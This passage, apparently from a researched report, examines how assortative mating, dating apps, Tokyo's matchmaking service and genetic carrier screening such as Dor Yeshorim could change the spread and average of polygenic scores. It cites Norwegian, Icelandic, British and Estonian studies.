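Starting from random pairing, the variance rises to V0 × (1 + m/2) in the first generation. If m stays constant, the variance keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps until it reaches an equilibrium:

equilibrium variance = V0 ÷ (1 − m)

Crow and Felsenstein derived both results. *rBahadur* (Border and Malik, 2023) uses the same equilibrium formula in simulation software. The table shows the rise above random pairing for several values of m.

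| Genetic partner correlation | Rise after one generation | Rise at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 7.5% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 0.37 | 18.5% | 59% |

When m is small, nearly half of the rise in variance comes in the first generation. According to *Assortative mating biases marker-based heritability estimators*, the variance typically gets close to equilibrium within ten generations. If people went back to pairing at random, half of the extra variance would disappear in one generation.

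If dating platforms raised the genetic partner correlation for some trait from 0.10 to 0.15 and kept it there, the equilibrium variance would rise from 1.11 to 1.18 times V0. That is an increase of about 6%, of which around 2.5 percentage points would arrive in the first generation. The SD of genetic values would rise by about 3%. The mean would stay the same, but the number of people at the extremes would grow by a larger percentage than the SD. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 135 people in 100,000 lie more than 3 SD above the mean, and as many lie more than 3 SD below it. At the new equilibrium, about 178 would lie beyond each of those original points, roughly a third more.

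The trait would change less, because environmental differences also contribute to its spread and the formula holds them constant. With a heritability of 0.5, a 6% rise in genetic variance raises the trait's variance by 3% and its SD by about 1.5%. The number of people beyond the 3 SD point would then rise by around 15% instead of a third. But environmental differences may change too. If two highly educated parents also pool their money and connections, the gap between families could widen for reasons unrelated to DNA.

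### Four ways for partners to be alike

The formula uses the correlation between partners' genetic values, which researchers can't determine directly from the partners' observed similarity. *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* (Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik, 2025) sets out the possible causes of this similarity, which have very different genetic consequences.

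Under direct assortment, people match on the trait itself, as when tall people choose tall partners. The genetic correlation between partners, m, is then their correlation in the trait multiplied by the trait's heritability. If partners' heights correlate at 0.2 and the heritability of height is 0.8, m is 0.16.

Under indirect assortment, people match on something correlated with the trait rather than on the trait itself. In Crow and Felsenstein's example, couples who match on height also have similar arm lengths, though few people choose a partner for arm length. The genetic correlation between partners can then be higher or lower than under direct assortment, depending on how much the variants that affect the trait also affect whatever people are matching on.

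Partners may match on family background. If people care about the social position of their future parents-in-law, partners will have similar upbringings. This has genetic consequences only to the extent that background and genes are correlated, which they often are for education, since educated parents pass on both. Partners may also have similar education because they grew up in the same town and its good schools raised the education of both. Their similarity then has no genetic consequences if the town's effect on education didn't influence who paired with whom and its residents don't differ genetically from other people.

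Finally, partners can grow more alike after they meet. They may eat the same meals or take up each other's smoking habits, but their DNA doesn't change, so this has no effect on the variants their children inherit. Sunde and colleagues consider this convergence unimportant for education, because most people complete their education fairly early in life.

Sunde and colleagues also include in assortative mating couples who are alike because they met at university, where admission had already selected people with similar characteristics. A dating platform's filters, rankings or reputation could sort people in the same way. The effect on the next generation depends on which characteristics people are sorted by and whether those characteristics share genetic influences with the trait in question.

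### Norwegian partners, siblings and in-laws

Much of the best evidence comes from the Norwegian Mother, Father and Child Cohort Study, which recruited expectant parents between 1999 and 2008 and collected DNA from both parents. *Modeling assortative mating and genetic similarities between partners, siblings, and in-laws* (Torvik, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) used DNA from 26,681 couples in the cohort, as well as 2,170 pairs of siblings, 3,905 pairs of siblings-in-law and 1,763 pairs of people whose partners were siblings.

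Comparing siblings-in-law helps show which traits couples match on. If partners match directly on a trait, the correlation between siblings-in-law should equal the correlation between partners multiplied by the correlation between siblings. For height, this gives 0.16 × 0.49, or 0.08, the same as the observed correlation. For education, it gives 0.42 × 0.39, or 0.16, but the observed correlation was 0.27. Matching on education alone would not produce such a high correlation, so couples must have matched on something else that runs in families and is associated with education. Torvik and colleagues suggest that couples may match on cognitive ability and conscientiousness as well as education, but their data could not identify the traits.

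Noise in polygenic scores makes partners look less alike genetically than they are. Torvik and colleagues therefore combined the scores with the traits of all these relatives to estimate how similar partners' actual genetic values were.

| Trait | Correlation in the trait | Correlation in polygenic scores | Estimated genetic partner correlation (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.37 (0.21 to 0.67) |
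| Height | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.13 (0.11 to 0.15) |
| Depression | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.11) |

Partners' similarity in a trait can be a misleading measure of their genetic similarity. Partners were slightly more alike in depressive symptoms than in height, but their genetic values were less alike for depression than for height.

For education, a correlation of 0.37 is higher than the 0.25 expected between half-siblings under random pairing, though it applies only to genetic variants linked to education. If this correlation lasted, the genetic variance would settle 59% above its level under random pairing, with a 95% range from 27% to about 200%. The model also assumes that people's genetic values are unrelated to the environments they grew up in, and Torvik and colleagues warn that it may overestimate heritability and, with it, the genetic similarity of relatives.

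Sunde, Eftedal and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic similarity between relatives*, returned to the same cohort once DNA was available from 47,135 couples with a child together. They compared partners' polygenic scores for sixteen traits and found a clear correlation for nine. The correlation was highest for education, at 0.14, compared with 0.07 for height and 0.04 for both body mass index and intelligence.

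None of the scores for psychiatric conditions correlated clearly between partners, but this is weak evidence that the partners' genes are unrelated. The depression score has a correlation of only 0.11 with depressive symptoms. Even if people matched directly on depression, the expected correlation between partners' scores would be about 0.0017, too small to detect in 47,135 couples.

Relatives' scores were also more alike than they would be if people paired at random, and the increase was proportionally larger for distant relatives. For education, the correlation was 0.56 between siblings instead of 0.50, and 0.20 between first cousins instead of 0.125. The proportional increase is larger for cousins because three couples contribute to their similarity: their shared grandparents and both sets of parents.

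The cohort includes children's DNA too, so the researchers could check whether the spread was still growing. The variance of the education score was 2.46% greater among the children than among their parents. If the score captures a third of the variance in true genetic values, the variance of those values grew by about 7.4%. About three generations of steady assortment, starting from random pairing, would produce this pattern. The researchers found no sign of further growth for height, as expected if people have matched on height for a long time. Torvik and colleagues had found no sign of growth for education, probably because their sample was smaller.

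Some of this similarity may reflect ancestry. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that spouses' DNA is most alike in variants that track ancestry, with education-linked variants second. The Norwegian researchers corrected for ancestry, though such corrections are imperfect. They also point out that it is hard to see how ancestry could make the children's scores vary more than the parents'. The mothers in this sample were born around 1974 and the children around 2005, so phone dating apps can't have caused the increase.

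### Education and family background

Researchers have often assumed that partners' genes for education are so similar because people match on intelligence. Sunde and colleagues (2025) tested this with population records on 1.5 million Norwegians in 212,070 extended families. Each family had two siblings, their partners and up to four children. The siblings were identical twins in 2,447 families and fraternal twins in 3,360.

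The design works because identical twins share their genes and most of their upbringing, but not their individual luck. If a person's own degree attracted their partner, the partner's education should be more similar to that person's than to the twin's. But it was almost as similar to the twin's. Sunde and colleagues infer that getting more education has only a minor influence on who someone has children with, and that the tendency towards education people share with their family matters more.

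They then estimated what people were matching on. Partners' years of education correlated at 0.47, but the underlying characteristics they matched on correlated at about 0.68. In the fullest version of the model, genes accounted for 29% of the differences in these characteristics, the environment that siblings share for 42%, and the overlap between the two for a further 18%. The characteristics were no more heritable than education itself, which counts against the idea that people were mainly matching on a highly heritable trait such as intelligence.

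Even so, partners were more alike genetically than direct assortment on education could explain. The estimated genetic partner correlation was 0.34, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 0.43, compared with about 0.20 under direct assortment. This is close to the earlier 0.37, although the parents were older and the method used no DNA. A version of the model that assumed direct assortment fitted the data much worse. The results depend on the usual assumptions of twin studies, such as that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins.

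Other traits also depart from direct assortment, though education may depart unusually far. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* cites a study that found departures in 29 of 51 traits.

### When partners match on different traits

One trait in a person can also correlate with a different trait in their partner. In the 2,936 families that *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* analysed, women with higher IQ scores tended to have taller partners (a correlation of 0.18), as did men with higher scores (0.11). The children of such couples tend to inherit height-raising variants from one parent and IQ-raising variants from the other. After a few generations, tall people will carry slightly more IQ-raising variants than short people, even if no variant affects both traits.

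In *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates* (2022), Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues examined how common this is, using data on 20 traits in 40,697 British couples and six psychiatric diagnoses in 373,283 Danish couples. They compared the correlations between partners with published estimates of how far the same genetic variants affect each pair of traits. The partner correlations accounted for 74% of the variation in these estimates. Some of the overlap may therefore come from who has children with whom, although geneticists had generally taken such estimates as evidence of shared biology.

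Border and colleagues simulated how quickly this can happen, using two traits with heritabilities of 0.5 and no variants in common. They paired people so that every correlation between partners' traits was 0.5. People's genetic values for the two traits correlated at 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three. A widely used statistical method overestimated these correlations as 0.21 and 0.44. Most real partner correlations across different traits are much weaker than 0.5, so the effect will usually be smaller.

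British DNA also provides direct evidence. People inherit each chromosome independently of the others, so if they paired at random, a genetic score from the odd-numbered chromosomes should not predict a score from the even-numbered ones. Border and colleagues found that such scores were correlated, and more strongly for traits on which partners were more alike. They estimate that this matching explains, on average, about a quarter of the overlap between the British traits. That figure is less certain because it assumes that people match directly on each trait and have done so equally strongly for generations. The Norwegian results contradict the first assumption for education.

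A platform that sorted people by one characteristic could therefore affect the spread of genetic values for other characteristics. If it helped tall men meet highly educated women, for instance, genetic variants for height and education would gradually become associated.

### More similar schooling, but not more similar genes

*The mechanism of assortative mating for educational attainment* reports that partners have become steadily more alike in education over the past 50 years in the United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark and Norway. Conley, Laidley and colleagues (2016), in *Assortative mating and differential fertility by phenotype and genotype*, studied 4,686 white Americans born between about 1920 and 1955. Spouses in the later cohorts were more alike in schooling, but not in their genetic scores for education. The correlation between spouses' scores was 0.13 overall, and it was flat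 or slightly falling across the cohorts.

One possible explanation is that couples had always matched on background and ability, but this showed in women's schooling only once they had enough access to education. However, the sample was small for measuring a trend, and education scores in 2016 were much less accurate than they are now. Conley and colleagues suspect that noise in the scores hid a real decline in genetic similarity. Their height result also calls for caution, because spouses' height scores correlated at 0.30, compared with 0.07 in Norway. Matching on height can't easily produce a correlation that large, since spouses' actual heights typically correlate at about 0.23, so shared ancestry may have inflated it.

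### How large a change would show up in DNA

To detect a platform's effect genetically, researchers could compare the polygenic scores of couples who met through it with those of other couples. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' partner correlations, that difference has to be about:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ number of couples in each group)

With 47,000 couples in each group, as many as the largest Norwegian study included in total, this comes to 0.018. Because the scores are noisy, a correlation of 0.14 between partners' education scores corresponds to a genetic partner correlation of around 0.35. A difference of 0.018 in the score correlation therefore corresponds to about 0.045 in the genetic correlation. A platform would have to change the genetic correlation among its couples by nearly as much as in the example above, where it rose from 0.10 to 0.15.

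How much the correlation between partners' schooling would have to rise depends on how the platform sorts people. If the platform strengthened the existing pattern, in which people match on background as well as education, the correlation would have to rise by about 0.05, for example from 0.42 to 0.47. If it sorted people only by their qualifications, as an education filter does, the correlation would have to rise by about 0.10, because qualifications reflect genetic values less closely. Hwang and colleagues' study of American marriages is consistent only with much smaller changes. A typical rise in Tinder's popularity changed the share of same-education marriages by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to a change of roughly 0.02 in the correlation.

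An effect on a whole country would be even harder to detect. If 27% of couples met through platforms, as in the recent American wedding survey, and meeting that way raised their genetic partner correlation by 0.05, the correlation across all couples would rise by only 0.0135. To detect that rise, researchers would need DNA from more than 500,000 couples before the change and as many after it. Studying the couples' children would not help, because the spread of the children's scores would change less than the correlation between their parents' scores, and that change would be harder to measure. With today's scores for depression, even a change from no similarity between partners to a perfect match would probably go undetected in two groups of 47,000 couples.

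## Who has children, and whether matching systems change it

When partners become more alike, genetic values in the population vary more, but their average changes only if people with some genotypes have more children than others. Researchers have found such differences in several countries, mostly among people who had their children before dating apps existed. Their estimates provide a baseline for judging any effect a matching system might add.

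Mills and Mathieson explain in *The challenge of detecting recent natural selection in human populations* (2022) that most methods detect selection over thousands of years or more. Researchers can now look for it over decades using very large DNA collections, such as UK Biobank, but the results are hard to interpret.

### Iceland's education score

Iceland is a good place to study who has children because the company deCODE genetics keeps a family tree that covers nearly all living Icelanders and most of their ancestors. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined this tree with DNA data. Their polygenic score for education came from a GWAS of 278,948 people, none of them Icelanders. It explained 3.74% of the differences in education among Icelanders, far less than the best scores do today.

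Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, each extra SD of the score went with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Timing was the main reason. Women whose score was 1 SD higher had their first child 0.59 years later on average, and men 0.44 years later. In their twenties, high-scoring women had fewer children than other women. They made up for this after 30, but not for the children other women had at 21 or younger. Births at those ages were 18% of the total, and without them the score had no correlation with women's family size.

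These figures give the change in the next generation's average score. Women had 0.084 fewer children per SD of the score, out of an average of 2.84, which is a relative difference of about 0.03. A mother passes on half of her DNA, so mothers lowered the average by half of that, or 0.015 SD per generation. The women were 27.5 years old on average when their children were born, so this is 0.0054 SD per decade. Fathers added 0.0033 SD, for a total decline of 0.0087 SD. High-scoring people also had their children later, and allowing for this raises the total to 0.0104 SD per decade.

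Kong and colleagues also compared the scores of people born in different years. The average fell by 0.018 SD per decade across all 129,808 participants, who were born between 1910 and 1990, but this overstates the decline. The company collected its samples from 1998 onwards, when many people born before 1940 had already died. People with high scores tended to live longer, so the oldest participants had higher scores than their generation as a whole. Among people born in 1940 or later, for whom this bias should be small, the average fell by 0.012 SD per decade, which is consistent with the figure from family sizes, given the margin of error.

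Kong and colleagues' final estimate was about 0.010 SD per decade, or 0.03 SD in a 30-year generation. That is less than a third of the 0.1 SD that Hugh-Jones and Edwards suggest might count as substantive. The score for height showed no clear trend, while the score for schizophrenia fell by about 0.008 SD per decade among people born from 1940.

Schooling accounted for only part of the link between the score and family size. Among women whose education was on record, each extra SD of the score was associated with 0.097 fewer children, or 0.071 fewer after adjusting for years of education. Men with higher scores also had fewer children, but among men with the same score, those with more schooling had slightly more. Looking only at Icelandic men's qualifications would give the wrong direction of selection.

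### What a weak score misses

A score that captures little of a trait's genetics will also miss much of any change in them. The score used by Kong and colleagues explains 3.74% of the differences in education. They assumed that all the relevant variants together explain 30%, and that the variants missing from the score affect family size in the same way as those in it. Under these assumptions, the decline in people's full genetic values is larger by a factor of √(30 ÷ 3.74), or about 2.8, which makes it 0.028 SD of those values per decade.

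They tested the square-root rule by building a second score from a smaller GWAS. It explained 2.52% of the differences in education, and they calculated that it fell by 0.0085 SD per decade. The better score, which explained 3.74%, fell 1.22 times as fast, as the rule predicts. But this tests the rule only between 2.52% and 3.74%, and the extrapolation extends to 30%.

### Britain: income, partners and age at first birth

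People who volunteer for studies such as UK Biobank also tend to be healthier and better-off than those who don't, and the link between polygenic scores and family size is weaker among them. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui corrected for this by giving more weight to participants from under-represented groups, to match the eligible population in education, employment, health, housing and other respects. This increased the estimated effects by 48% on average. After weighting, 23 of the 33 scores had a clear correlation with number of children. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health generally went with fewer children.

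These correlations were much stronger in some groups than in others. For a typical score, the effect was about seven times as large in the lowest income category as in the highest, and 3.5 times as large among the least educated as among the most educated. These ratios may be somewhat inflated, because they include only scores with a clear effect in the lower category, and an effect is more likely to look clear if chance has exaggerated it. The typical effect was nearly four times as large among people who weren't living with a partner when they joined the study as among people who were.

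The link between genetic scores and number of children could even reverse depending on the mother's age at first birth. Higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and major depression were linked to more children among the third of mothers who had started youngest, but to fewer among the others. When the researchers compared women who had their first child at the same age, 18 of the 33 effects changed sign. Variants can therefore become more common because they are linked to early motherhood, even if women who carry them have fewer children than others who start at the same age.

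Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain much of this with an economic theory of family size. In their model, people value both income and children, and each child takes up working time. A higher wage means losing more pay for that time, which favours fewer children. It also lets a parent give up some pay and still live comfortably, which favours more. In the version they use, the first effect is stronger at low incomes, and the two come closer to balancing as incomes rise. The first effect is also stronger for single parents, who do more of the childcare themselves. Variants associated with earning power would then become rarer mainly through the choices of poorer people and people without partners.

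The theory has some support beyond the patterns that inspired it. The more strongly a score was correlated with education or with pay in a first job, the more strongly it tended to be selected against. Educational attainment accounted for about a quarter of a typical score's effect on family size. Adjusting for participants' answer to a question about risk-taking hardly changed the results. This adjustment tested a plausible alternative explanation, that people who take risks may have children earlier and more often by accident.

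The researchers also used participants' numbers of siblings to study the parents' generation, and found that selection acted on the same scores in much the same way. Those estimates can't include people in the older generation who had no children, because they have no sons or daughters to join a study. The estimates are therefore little help in judging how childlessness affects selection.

### American scores and Estonian schooling

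Beauchamp (2016) found a similar pattern among about 20,000 Americans born between 1931 and 1953. Those with a stronger genetic tendency towards more education had fewer children on average. Hugh-Jones and Edwards extended this kind of analysis to three generations of Americans and again found selection against genetic scores correlated with more education. Selection was stronger among low-income and unmarried parents, as the economic theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, it was not stronger among less educated or younger parents. After correction for noise in the scores, selection on some health traits was about as strong as selection on cognitive traits.

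The relationship between education and family size can also differ between men and women. In *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, Meitern and Hõrak (2025) used the national population register to follow people born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had the most children throughout, on average 0.4 more than women with higher education. In the 1959 birth cohort the gap was nearly one child. Among men born since the 1950s, those with only primary education had the fewest children, and in the later cohorts those with higher education generally had the most.

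Some of the difference among men may come from the records. The register links every birth to a mother, but to a father only if the mother names him. Meitern and Hõrak suspect that unnamed fathers are more often poorly educated. If so, the register overstates childlessness among poorly educated men.

The Estonian register has no DNA data, so it can't show whether education-linked variants became rarer. If those variants followed schooling exactly, selection through fathers would have offset some of the selection through mothers, but the Icelandic results for men are a reason not to assume that they did. Still, the Estonian figures show that less educated men can have fewer children than more educated men even without dating apps, since the youngest men in the data were already 35 when Tinder launched in 2012.

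### Why schooling rose while the score fell

The genetic decline is very slow compared with changes in how people live. In the Icelandic data, the score fell by 0.010 SD per decade, which corresponds to about two or three days of education. If the extrapolation to all variants is right, the loss is nearer three weeks per decade, or about half a year in a century. Opening more secondary schools and universities can add years of education within a generation.

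IQ shows the same contrast. Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, those with an education score 1 SD higher averaged 3.8 more IQ points. The measured fall in the education score would therefore lower IQ by 0.04 points per decade, or by 0.3 points when extrapolated to all variants. Kong and colleagues compare this with an estimate that IQ results rose by 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as the extrapolated decline. The 0.3-point figure may be too high, because some of the link between the education score and IQ probably comes from the homes in which people with high education scores grew up.

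The researchers stress that the selection depends on social conditions and could change direction. Births to parents aged 21 or younger drove the Icelandic result, so a change in when people start families might weaken it.

### More couples or fewer?

A matching system could change who has children by changing who finds a partner at all. The evidence on marriage rates is mixed. Bellou found that they rose with early broadband, Jung and Lusher found that they didn't change with Tinder's popularity, and Ershov and colleagues estimated that they fell with the use of dating apps. IZA's *Search and mating*, a summary of Bellou's research, estimates that broadband raised American marriage rates roughly 13–30% above what they would otherwise have been.

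Broadband also changed how people worked and spent their evenings, so Bellou's result doesn't isolate the effect of dating sites. Jung and Lusher's study addresses the question more directly, though it relies on Google searches for Tinder to measure use. Hwang and colleagues note that states with more of these searches in 2013 also had higher spending on dating apps in 2024, which suggests that the searches track use.

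Even if Tinder had no effect on the marriage rate, it could still cause selection. Suppose an app helped 1,000 graduates to marry and prevented 1,000 people who left school at 16 from marrying. The number of marriages would stay about the same, but genetic variants linked to more education would probably become slightly more common in the next generation. To estimate selection, researchers therefore need to know whose chances changed. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, people with high incomes and people in densely populated areas were more likely to have used online dating. Variants linked to high earnings are already becoming rarer, and platforms would counteract that trend if they help their users start families, or add to it if they keep users single for longer.

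A natural experiment at American universities suggests that more dating does not necessarily lead to more couples. Tinder advertised heavily in fraternities and sororities when it launched, so Buyukeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) compared how the lives of members and other students changed after the app arrived. Tinder increased sexual activity but made little difference to long-term relationships. It also made dating success more unequal, especially among men.

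That inequality may not carry over to the number of children men have. A man who goes on 50 dates and a man who goes on three may each have two children with one woman. Even if the number of children did become more unequal, the average score would stay the same unless men with more children had different scores from men with fewer. Random drift would become slightly stronger, but in a country of millions it would remain tiny.

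### Births and the age of parents

Few researchers have linked meeting online to having children. *Meeting online and family-related outcomes* (Danielsbacka, Tanskanen and Billari, 2020) used a German survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly. According to a summary by Population Europe, the data covered 8,177 people in three age groups, the youngest born in the early 1990s. In that youngest group, people who had met their partner online were more likely to intend to have a child.

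Plans to have children don't reliably predict births. People who want a family may be more willing to put effort into searching online, so the association between meeting online and planning to have children doesn't show that meeting online made anyone want them.

It is also too early to know how many children the first people to use dating apps as young adults will have. A woman who was 20 when Tinder launched fully in 2013 turned 33 in 2026 and may have children for another decade. The British, American and Icelandic selection studies counted the children of people born much earlier, so their results describe conditions before dating apps.

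If apps encourage people to keep looking, they might delay births. Whether a delay alone makes variants rarer depends on whether the population is growing. Kong and colleagues derived a formula for this:

change in average score per year from timing = −(delay per SD of score) × ln(average number of children ÷ 2) ÷ (average age of parents at birth)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is positive for numbers above 1, zero at 1 and negative below 1. The Icelandic women had 2.84 children on average, so the logarithm was positive and later births lowered the average score. In a population with exactly two children per person, delay alone has no effect. If the average is below two, each generation is smaller than the last. Families that have children later go through fewer generations in a century and so shrink less, which favours the variants associated with delay.

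Suppose people average 1.5 children, are 30 on average when their children are born, and have children half a year later for each extra SD of an education score. This difference in timing would raise the average score by about 0.0016 SD per decade, roughly a sixth as fast as it fell in Iceland. That is the whole effect only if people who start later have as many children as everyone else.

People who have their first child later often have fewer children. Among Icelandic mothers, the score no longer clearly predicted number of children once the researchers accounted for age at first birth. In Estonia, women with primary education who had their first child 1 SD later than others in their birth cohort had fewer children, by about 30% of the cohort's average family size. For women with higher education, the difference was 14%. The same delay could therefore reduce births more in one group than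 in another, and that difference would probably affect the average score more than the delay itself.

### Tokyo Enmusubi

Some governments hope that software can raise the number of births by helping people to marry. The best-documented example is TOKYO Enmusubi, a matchmaking service that the Tokyo Metropolitan Government launched in September 2024. Tokyo had a fertility rate of 0.96 children per woman in 2025, compared with 1.14 for all of Japan, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*. In a 2022 city survey, 69.3% of those who wanted to marry within a year were not actively looking for a partner. Some didn't know how to begin, and some found matchmaking services too expensive.

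Joining takes more effort than joining an ordinary dating app. Applicants must prove with an official certificate that they are unmarried, declare that they want to marry, and pass an online interview. They also answer a questionnaire about their values and preferences, which the AI uses to recommend partners. Members see a three-level compatibility rating for each recommendation. In The Star's *'Appy marriages* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, one man said that a high rating encourages people who are unsure whether to meet someone. The rating might therefore work partly by making people more willing to meet, however well it predicts compatibility.

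By June 2025 more than 20,000 people had applied, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Governor Attends the 1st 'Tokyo Marriage Support Meeting' for FY2025* (2025). By 30 June 2026, around 36,000 had applied and 16,000 of them had become registered members. The city counted 760 couples in serious relationships and 265 couples who had married. Three months later, News On Japan reported about 17,000 registrations and 337 marriages, so the pace was rising.

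The 265 couples are 530 people, or 3.3% of the membership in June. This doesn't show how well the service works, because there is no comparison group. Members wanted to marry enough to prove they were single and go through an interview, so many would have kept looking elsewhere without the service. If 3% of similar people would have married over the same period without it, the service increased the number who married by only about 50. If only 1% would have, it increased the number by about 370. Many members had joined only recently, though, and some of them will marry later.

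At the meeting in June 2025, Tokyo's governor, Yuriko Koike, called the city's rising number of marriages a positive sign. But marriages also rose slightly across Japan in 2025, which a service for Tokyo can't explain.

Tokyo could learn more from its matchmaking events, such as an evening at an amusement park for 400 people. It has held 31 since the 2023 financial year, with about 3,700 participants, but doesn't systematically track what happens to them afterwards. The events often attract more applicants than there are places. If the city drew lots for places and later asked both winners and losers whether they had married or had children, it could fairly estimate the events' effect on marriages and births.

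The city is still spending much more on matchmaking. Its budget for the 2026 financial year is about 700 million yen, nearly as much as it spent in the previous three years combined. Neighbouring prefectures run far smaller programmes. Kanagawa has budgeted 42.75 million yen for a project called Koi Kana!, and Saitama has budgeted 8.91 million yen to help young people meet.

Even under generous assumptions, Enmusubi could have changed the population's genes only very slightly so far. If all 337 couples each had two children whom they would not otherwise have had, those 674 children would equal about 0.1% of the 671,236 babies born to Japanese nationals in 2025. If all 674 were born in one year and their average polygenic score for some trait were 0.2 SD above that of other babies, the average for that year's births would rise by 0.0002 SD.

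### People who stay single

Since selection in Britain and the United States was stronger among people without partners, a system that helped more people find partners might also weaken selection. Suppose a score's effect on family size is 3.8 times as strong among people without a partner as among people with one, as in a typical British case, and the share without a partner falls from 25% to 20%. The average strength of selection within the two groups would then fall by about 8%. This assumes newly partnered people behave like those who already had partners. They may not, because the traits and circumstances that kept them single could also affect how many children they have.

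Software might also keep people single. AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, could take time and attention away from finding a human partner. They could also give shy people practice and confidence. A survey finding that companion users are more often single wouldn't show that companions keep people single, because single people have more reason to try one. Researchers would have to follow people from before they started using a companion, and ideally give some of them access at random. The effect on how many children users have can't be fully measured yet, because companions have been in wide use for only a few years and most young users are far from the end of their childbearing years.

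It is possible to calculate how large the genetic effect would be if a companion or a dating platform did leave more people childless:

fall in the average score = extra share left childless × (their average score − everyone else's average score)

In a group of 100 people, for example, 5 have an average score of 0.2 SD and the other 95 an average of 0. The average for all 100 is 0.01 SD. If the 5 have no children and the others all have the same number, the children's expected average is 0, so the average falls by 0.01 SD in one generation. This assumes that the 5 would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else, and that the number of children the others have doesn't change.

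The table gives the shift for other values and, in brackets, its size relative to the Icelandic decline of 0.03 SD per 30-year generation.

| Extra share left childless | Score gap of 0.05 SD | Score gap of 0.1 SD | Score gap of 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 SD (2%) | 0.001 SD (3%) | 0.002 SD (7%) |
| 5% | 0.0025 SD (8%) | 0.005 SD (17%) | 0.01 SD (33%) |
| 10% | 0.005 SD (17%) | 0.01 SD (33%) | 0.02 SD (67%) |

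Leaving an extra 5% of people childless would be a large social change, and a gap of 0.2 SD is also large. On the Icelandic score, people with 1 SD more schooling, or about 3.5 years, average only about 0.19 SD higher. If a platform disadvantaged people purely according to their schooling, a gap of 0.2 SD would require those left childless to differ from everyone else by more than three years of education. With half that difference in schooling, the shift would be about 0.005 SD, or a sixth of the Icelandic decline. A more accurate score would show a larger shift but also a larger decline in Iceland, so the proportion would be similar. The gap could be wider if a platform sorted people by other characteristics that the score also captures.

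If the extra childlessness affected only men, the shift would be half as large. When 5% more men have no children but women have as many as before, other men must father the children those men would have had. In the example with a gap of 0.2 SD, the fathers' average changes by 0.01 SD, the mothers' average stays the same, and the children's average changes by 0.005 SD.

The average education score is already falling. A dating platform would speed up that decline if it made people with high scores more likely to stay childless, and slow it if it did so for people with low scores.

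## Matching people by their genetic data

Ordinary dating platforms don't use DNA data, but some matching systems use genetic test results. The best-established ones aim to prevent recessive diseases. They can nearly eliminate a disease while hardly changing the population's genes.

### Carriers

A person develops a recessive disease only if both copies of a particular gene are faulty. Someone with one faulty copy is a carrier and is usually healthy. When two carriers have a child, each has a 50% chance of passing on the faulty copy, so the child has a 25% chance of having the disease and a 50% chance of being a carrier. If only one parent is a carrier, none of the children will have the disease.

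Tay-Sachs disease is a well-studied example. A baby with it seems healthy at first, then loses movement and sight and usually dies before age five. There is no cure. *Tay Sachs disease in Australia* (Lew, Proos and colleagues, 2012) gives a carrier rate of 1 in 27 among Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, and 1 in 250 in general populations.

### How Dor Yeshorim checks a couple

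Tay-Sachs carrier screening began in the United States in 1971. When both partners were carriers, a couple could have each pregnancy tested and end it if the fetus was affected. This did not suit strictly Orthodox Jews, who reject abortion. Their families also arrange most marriages, and news that a son or daughter was a carrier could spoil the chances of a good match. In 1983 Yosef Ekstein, a Brooklyn rabbi who lost four children to Tay-Sachs, founded Dor Yeshorim to avoid both problems.

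Nautilus' *Blessed by Science* (2015) describes Dor Yeshorim's procedure. The organisation takes blood from high-school students who are not yet engaged and gives each an identification number, but no result. When two families consider a match, they or the matchmaker phone a hotline and give both numbers. If both young people carry the same disease, the operator says the match is bad, and the organisation offers genetic counselling. If only one or neither is a carrier, the operator says the match is good. A carrier can therefore marry without anyone, including the carrier, finding out that they carry a disease. Couples can ignore the warning, but most break off the match.

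The system is much simpler than a dating app's ranking because it only warns against certain pairs and doesn't suggest matches. Dor Yeshorim reports that it screened 44,567 people in 2025 and checked 54,765 potential couples. It found 756 of them incompatible, about one in 72. Hearing loss accounted for 172 of these results, cystic fibrosis for 96 and Tay-Sachs for 72. The Tay-Sachs results amount to about one in 760 couples checked, as expected if 1 person in 28 were a carrier. Lew and colleagues give a similar carrier rate.

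The number of sick children the service prevents is harder to estimate, because families check a match early and many of the 72 Tay-Sachs couples would never have married anyway. If all 72 had married and had six children each, around 108 of the 432 children would have had the disease.

The system's most unusual feature is that it withholds people's own results. Lerner and Berman, in *Carrier screening*, expect many people to be uneasy with this, and Britain's National Health Service gives people their own Tay-Sachs results. Zlotogora (2019), in *The Israeli national population program of genetic carrier screening for reproductive purposes*, argues for giving couples only a joint result. Couples need to know whether their children are at risk, and learning that one partner is a carrier can cause needless worry, especially during pregnancy. Individual results can also reveal more than people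 asked for. For example, variants that cause Gaucher disease are a risk factor for Parkinson's disease in carriers.

Any such service must also decide which diseases justify ending a match. Dor Yeshorim's *Policy and Standards* limits testing to common, incurable recessive diseases that are serious or fatal and have reliable tests. But severity can be hard to judge. Desnick (2008), in *Tay-Sachs Disease*, reports that prenatal screening programmes found 35 people with Gaucher disease, two-thirds of whom had noticed no symptoms. Some critics have accused Ekstein of practising eugenics, particularly as the list of diseases has grown.

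### What happened to Tay-Sachs births

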